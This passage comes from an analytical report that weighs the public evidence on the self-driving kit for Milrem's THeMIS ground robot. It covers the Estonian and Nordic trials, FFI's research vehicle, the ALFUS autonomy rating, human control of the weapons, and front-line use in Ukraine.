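The organisers did not rank the vehicles, but they planned a more careful account than press releases. An international team was to write reports for the defence forces, partner countries and companies, according to Otsus in New Atlas' *Estonia hosts field trials of autonomous military robots*. Shephard's *Estonian UGV trial demonstrates work done and work to be done* cites an official who said, before the report was public, that the vehicles had shown a high level of autonomy. Otsus presented results at an industry conference in 2024, according to Defence iQ's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Autonomy Trials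 in Estonia*, but no public version of the report seems to have followed.

According to PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground Systems 2 (iUGS 2)* (2025), countries have not been very successful at sharing the results of their UGV projects and are duplicating some tests. An army in one of the partner countries may already have the Läsna report.

### Trials by armies since 2023

In early 2024, Dutch and German troops brought a THeMIS with a remote-controlled weapon to the US Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment at Fort Moore, Georgia, where soldiers try out new equipment in mock battles. *Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment tests emerging battlefront advancements* (Streff, 2024) describes a programme of 48 concepts over 50 days, including training. The article, written for the US Army while the experiment was under way, doesn't mention self-driving.

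Milrem's own release describes MIFIK's use in the US Army's Expeditionary Warrior Experiment in a single sentence. The vehicles carried MIFIK and "successfully partook in autonomous functions experiments on various terrain and environments", according to ASDNews' *Milrem Robotics Successfully Concludes US Army's Expeditionary Warrior Experiment* (2024). The company does not describe the tasks or say how often soldiers had to take over. Without those details, the experiment adds very little to the evidence on MIFIK's driving.

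Sweden's trials ought to be more informative, because the country bought its THeMIS with MIFIK specifically to test it. Milrem could not tell Savage when they would begin, and no results seem to be public. A THeMIS took part in the 2025 Arctic Strike exercise with Sweden's procurement agency and the defence company Saab, but Defence Industry Europe's *Milrem Robotics integrates Saab’s Sirius Compact sensor with THeMIS UGV* (2025) is mostly about the electronic warfare sensor the vehicle carried and gives no driving results.

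Sweden is also well placed to compare products. It planned to buy and evaluate four different UGVs between 2024 and 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Sweden procures VIKING uncrewed ground vehicle for autonomous military programme*. Its purchases include Rheinmetall's Mission Master, one of the vehicles at Läsna.

In 2026, the procurement agency invited companies to offer light UGVs of up to 500 kg. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FMV seeks new military solutions for unmanned ground vehicles* (2026), the agency considered autonomy, terrain mobility, operator support and communications often inadequate in current systems. This criticism was about the market in general, not specifically the THeMIS, which is much heavier than the vehicles it sought.

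Denmark has bought four THeMIS vehicles and four British ones for a test programme that was due to start in January 2026. The programme is meant to identify the vehicles' technical performance and limitations, according to Defence Leaders' *Denmark Acquires Uncrewed Ground Vehicles for Combat Testing and Modern Warfare*. The results could be useful evidence on MIFIK if the THeMIS vehicles have the kit and Denmark publishes what it finds.

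Results from other vehicles suggest that forests remained difficult three years after Läsna. At ELROB in June 2026, an international jury assessed 21 teams. The organiser's account, Fraunhofer FKIE's *ELROB 2026* (2026), reports that many systems had significant difficulties in wooded terrain, especially in narrow passages or when something moved in front of them. ELROB's founder, Frank Schneider, said the vehicles themselves were mature but no complete system of vehicle, software and user interface had convincingly overcome all the challenges. The account does not mention Milrem.

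### FFI's tests on a THeMIS

FFI's work with its research vehicle, Tor, is the closest thing to an independent test of self-driving on a THeMIS. Tor has Milrem's chassis but FFI's sensors and driving software, so this work does not test MIFIK.

In an early field experiment in autumn 2022, Tor sometimes had trouble driving itself, and its sensor hardware developed faults. FFI's *LandX22* rates the autonomy experiment "partly successful".

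By 2026 FFI had a more complete system, and Thoresen and colleagues had defined a set of benchmark routes, from open fields and dirt roads to narrow trails and forest, so that they could test later versions of the software on the same ground. They also ran Tor in long-range trials and further demonstrations, with no predefined path to follow.

Tor managed open terrain and wide vehicle trails. It struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, much like the vehicles at Läsna and ELROB. The researchers say this was mainly because the software could not classify terrain by type and lacked a robust way to make decisions in difficult situations.

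Thoresen and colleagues also found that randomness, rather than consistent reasoning, influenced the vehicle's decisions. This second problem may be worse for the operator, who can plan routes around tall grass if the vehicle always stops there, but has to watch it every time if it sometimes drives through and sometimes gets stuck. The researchers concluded that the software was not yet ready for operational use.

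Another FFI researcher, Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke, described a similar limit after a ten-day Arctic trial in February 2026, in which a THeMIS carried a Norwegian weapon station. In FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* (2026), he says the technology is already good enough for transport on fixed roads or routes, but that vehicles have difficulty finding their way through terrain fast enough to avoid being exposed for too long.

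FFI's results suggest that dense forest is a hard problem for the whole field, since teams with different sensors and software have had trouble in the same places. They also show that Milrem's chassis alone does not solve it. This difficulty makes Väärsi's claim about the densest forest more impressive if true, and it is a good reason to ask for the supporting data.

Tor's failures and successes don't show how MIFIK would perform. Milrem may have solved problems that FFI has not, and a kit that performs well in forest could still have faults of its own on an open field.

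## How much of the driving people still do

Even when software does the steering, somebody has to choose the destination, draw the route, watch the drive and take over when the vehicle gets stuck. These jobs could keep a soldier busy even if MIFIK steered perfectly, so a buyer should ask about each one separately.

### What Milrem's wording leaves to people

Milrem Robotics makes its strongest claim for MIFIK in the brochure, where it says commanders can have vehicles carry out missions "independently using waypoint navigation". This is much less than full independence, because a person still chooses the goal and the waypoints.

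On the same page, the company promises to reduce the "cognitive burden on drivers and operators", a more modest claim because it implies that drivers and operators are still needed. Milrem makes a similar promise for the cargo version of the THeMIS, but that relief comes from carrying soldiers' equipment, which the vehicle can do without MIFIK. Without self-driving, the vehicle lightens the whole squad's load, but one of the soldiers has to drive it full-time.

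Milrem describes the Type-X, a 12-tonne combat vehicle, as navigating autonomously while live information keeps the operator "in the loop". In writing about military autonomy, that phrase usually means that a system needs a person's approval before it acts. Milrem may mean only that the operator can see what the vehicle is doing.

Milrem makes its strongest claim about the Havoc, saying in a sponsored article for Calibre Defence that autonomous navigation frees crew members to operate turrets and sensors. Nobody can aim a turret and watch the road at the same time, so this works only if the vehicle can drive unsupervised for minutes at a time and stop safely when something goes wrong. Milrem has not published figures showing that the Havoc can do this.

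| Milrem's wording | Who chooses the goal | Who draws the route | Who watches | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions "independently" (MIFIK) | A person | A person sets waypoints, the vehicle fills the gaps | Not stated | Not stated |
| Less "cognitive burden" (MIFIK) | A person | A person sets waypoints | Probably the driver or operator | Probably the driver or operator |
| Operator "in the loop" (Type-X) | Not stated | Not stated | The operator | Not stated |
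| Crew freed for other work (Havoc) | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody full-time, if the claim holds | Not stated |

The last two columns matter most for staffing. An operator can plan a route beforehand, when less busy, but watching the vehicle takes as long as the drive.

### The ALFUS rating

The brochure gives one number that seems to measure human involvement, a level of "4+" on ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). A working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed this framework in the 2000s to give armies and manufacturers a common way to describe autonomy.

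The ALFUS framework rates a system on three axes. *Human independence* is how much the system does without a person, which an assessor might measure by how long an operator spends on planning and control. *Mission complexity* covers the number and difficulty of the tasks and how much coordination they need. *Environmental complexity* covers terrain, obstacles, weather and similar conditions. All three matter because crossing a forest without help is much harder than crossing an empty car park.

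The overall scale runs from 0, where a person controls everything remotely, to 10, where the system handles the hardest missions in extreme environments with almost no human interaction. Level 4 is at the bottom of the middle band, which covers moderately complex missions in moderately difficult surroundings with a fair amount of human involvement. A vehicle at this level would still need an operator regularly.

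A single number can also hide large differences that would matter to an army short of drivers, since ALFUS lets users choose their own measures and weights. If an assessor averages the three axes, a vehicle that scores 7 for human independence, 3 for mission and 2 for environment gets a 4, and so does one that scores 2, 4 and 6. The first drives almost alone on easy ground, while the second can handle rough ground but needs constant help.

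Milrem claims the "4+" rating for route planning, object avoidance and geo-mapping, which are features of its command-and-control software, not of MIFIK. The software also offers flight control for drones, and avoiding objects in open air is a different problem from steering a tracked vehicle around a fallen tree. Milrem doesn't say which vehicles the rating covers, or whether object avoidance relies on live sensor data or on obstacles already marked on a map.

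The company also doesn't say who assessed the system or give scores for the separate axes. No test behind the rating seems to be public. Even if the rating is fair, a buyer can't use it to work out how often a THeMIS with MIFIK needs help.

### Who controls the weapons

Self-driving is separate from weapon control. The armed THeMIS carries a remote weapon station, a gun on a motorised mount that a person aims and fires from a distance. An army could automate either the driving or the weapon and have a soldier control the other remotely.

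When Milrem's chief executive, Väärsi, presented an armed THeMIS in 2017, he said he was talking about remotely controlled systems "where human operators make all the important decisions", not "AI driven systems", according to ASDNews' *FN Herstal and Milrem Robotics Exhibit a Weaponized Unmanned* (2017).

Milrem's other statements are less specific. Its undated *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions* lists "Meaningful Human Control" among its principles. Governments and campaigners use this term widely but disagree on what it requires. It could mean that a person approves every shot, or only that a person sets the limits and can call off an attack.

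Milrem's recent sales material uses the word "remote", which suggests a person at the controls. In late 2025 the company promoted the armed THeMIS for "remote threat identification and engagement", according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Milrem Robotics showcases THeMIS Combat Cargo UGV at Defense Security 2025*. In June 2026 it offered a version with two grenade launchers for "remote fire support", according to EDR Magazine's *Milrem Robotics demonstrates robotic C-UAS and combat systems for eastern flank defence*. These product descriptions don't commit Milrem to keeping a person at the controls.

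Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, describe the THeMIS as "capable of autonomous targeting". They cite FFI's 2021 paper, which is about driving and doesn't support the claim, and a Milrem product page that they consulted in December 2023. A manufacturer's web page would be weak evidence for such a serious capability even if its wording were explicit.

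The claim may still have some basis. In the brochure, Milrem Robotics lists "target detection" among the autonomous functions of its command software and mentions "collaborative targeting software" for a THeMIS with a heavy gun. But target detection might only mean drawing a box around a vehicle on the operator's screen, and there seems to be no public evidence that a THeMIS chooses which vehicle to attack or opens fire by itself.

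Other companies are testing more automation on Milrem's vehicles. In June 2026 Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, was working on a shotgun mount meant to detect, track and engage drones "with as much autonomy as possible", according to Janes. A small attack drone may leave a person only seconds to react, so there is more pressure to automate anti-drone weapons than those aimed at people or vehicles. The project appears unconnected to MIFIK.

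### THeMIS in Ukraine

Ukraine is the largest user of the THeMIS and has operated it since 2022. *Milrem outlines plans for Havoc and Vector* (Kemp, 2026) reports that Milrem had delivered 70 by early March 2026 and expected to reach 150 by the end of the year. According to Janes, the company had earlier aimed for 200 in the country by the end of 2025. Some of the new vehicles come from a plant in the Netherlands, which had built its first by June 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*).

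A company official told Kemp that 90% of the vehicles for Ukraine are the basic version, which carries cargo and evacuates casualties, though Ukrainian forces may modify them after delivery. Others clear mines, using a plough and an arm for probing suspicious objects.

There seems to be no public information on whether any of the THeMIS vehicles in Ukraine carry MIFIK. Most probably don't, since Milrem sells the kit as an extra and calls these vehicles basic. In the sponsored article, it advertises AI navigation for the Havoc but mentions nothing similar for these THeMIS. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* describes the upgrades as extra armour and radio packs, which one would expect on vehicles that people drive remotely. Ukrainian companies fit some of the equipment, though, so a few vehicles could have driving software from another supplier.

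Milrem calls remote operation "key to safeguarding the operator". It reports thousands of hours of supply missions and says no THeMIS in Ukraine has been lost to jamming, which it credits to an encrypted link and robust communication protocols. Encryption prevents an enemy from reading or faking commands, but a strong jammer can still drown out the signal. Milrem's statement would also be true if a vehicle lost contact for ten minutes and then recovered.

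Later in the same article, Milrem recommends autonomous navigation for the Havoc partly because it helps against jamming, "a top concern for any military". The two passages are compatible, but they suggest that Milrem doesn't think a good radio is enough on its own. According to Janes, Milrem was testing a Starlink satellite link for the THeMIS in early 2025. Such a link solves the problem of range, but the operator still has to steer and the vehicle still depends on a signal.

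All this makes the Ukrainian record good evidence for the chassis and the remote controls. It adds almost nothing to the evidence on MIFIK.

### A robot that drove most of a 20 km route

Better figures on self-driving at the front come from a different ground robot, which used driving software from the German company Apex.AI, not Milrem. In October 2026 the Ukrainian National Guard's Lava regiment announced that the robot had driven itself for 93% of a 20 km supply route near Kharkiv. An operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

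Before the mission, another system travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. During the mission, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software planned the manoeuvres. The operator could change the route and set a speed for each section.

Driving this way is closer to retracing a known route than to finding a new one. The scan may attract attention, and later shelling can leave craters where the model shows a flat road. The cameras are meant to handle such changes, but the published figures don't show how many the robot encountered.

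*Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) seems to describe the same run. According to the headline, the robot covered almost 20 km "with no one steering", but the operator drove 1.4 km. Mukhina also reports that the crew could watch for mines and drones while the software drove.

The operator took over just before dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which draws on an interview with the battalion's commander, Andrii Kopach. Similar ground also forced takeovers in the 2023 Estonian trials. But AI can currently handle only 20 to 30% of typical routes on average because of difficult terrain and barriers, according to the article.

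The gap between 93% and 20 to 30% matters enormously for staffing. Kopach told Militarnyi that the operator's job is changing from driver to dispatcher, and that the eventual goal is for one person to supervise several vehicles. Suppose that each vehicle needs a driver for 7% of the time and that these moments occur independently. With five vehicles, two or more would need the operator at once about 4% of the time:

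$$1 - 0.93^5 - 5 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.04$$

An army could probably accept that, as long as a waiting vehicle had somewhere safe to stop. The problem would be worse in a convoy, because all the vehicles would reach the same thicket within minutes of each other.

Suppose the software drives 25% of the distance and a person drives the rest. Two vehicles would need one and a half drivers, so one operator couldn't keep both moving. At that level, self-driving gives the operator some rest but doesn't reduce the number of operators.

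A second Ukrainian case involves a much longer mission, a 17-hour front-line route on which the manufacturer Tencore says its AI kit drove ground robots (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Nobody can concentrate on a screen for 17 hours, so remote driving would take several shifts. Tencore presents the operation as a world first, though in November it had called an earlier mission only "maybe" the first.

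### When a remote driver is the better choice

Self-driving would help most where the radio link is weak. A remotely driven vehicle that loses its signal has to stop, which makes it an easy target in the open. A self-driving vehicle could continue to the next waypoint or turn back.

But the vehicle also needs a link whenever it needs help. If the Lava robot had lost contact just before the dense vegetation, it might have waited there until the signal returned, even though it had driven almost all the rest of the route by itself. Self-driving therefore protects best against jamming in places where the vehicle can drive without help. Forests are a problem because trees weaken many radio signals and are also hard for the driving software to handle.

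Remote driving can be cheaper than using an autonomy kit. InternetUA reports that ground robots on active parts of the front usually survive only three or four missions. As an illustration, a €100,000 vehicle that lasts four missions costs €25,000 per mission in lost equipment. If a driving kit added €40,000 to the price, the vehicle would have to survive at least six missions to cost less per mission. The kit might extend the vehicle's life that much if it gave the operator more time to look out for drones, but no published figures show such an effect.

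The THeMIS seems to last longer than that. Kemp reports that only two of those in Ukraine were believed to be out of service by March 2026, which would spread the price of a kit over many more missions. The comparison with other robots is rough because nobody has published how many missions each vehicle ran or how exposed it was. An expensive kit could also be captured, which could reveal how its sensors and software work. Fiorenza reports that Russia has offered a bounty for a THeMIS and has already captured one.

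Mines are a more serious objection because they can make obstacle avoidance dangerous. In the sponsored article, Milrem says that mines and unexploded ordnance lie along the shoulders of many Ukrainian roads, where they threaten vehicles that swerve to avoid fire. Software that detects a wreck on the road might steer onto a smooth, empty shoulder that is mined, because lidar measures the surface and can't detect a buried mine.

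Neither MIFIK nor a remote driver can see a buried mine, but the driver may know that engineers have cleared only the roadway, or may notice freshly dug soil. MIFIK's forbidden areas could help if someone has marked the shoulders on the map. On a road with uncleared shoulders, a commander might prefer a vehicle that simply stops at an obstacle and calls for a person.

Unpredictable ground raises a similar problem. Milrem says the THeMIS kept working through the muddy season, when heavy trucks and tanks could not. This was due to its tracks and its human drivers, who could judge from experience whether a flooded rut was worth the risk. Driving software would have to make the same judgement without seeing the bottom of the rut. If it guessed wrong, the vehicle could get stuck within range of enemy drones, and someone might have to go out on foot to recover it.
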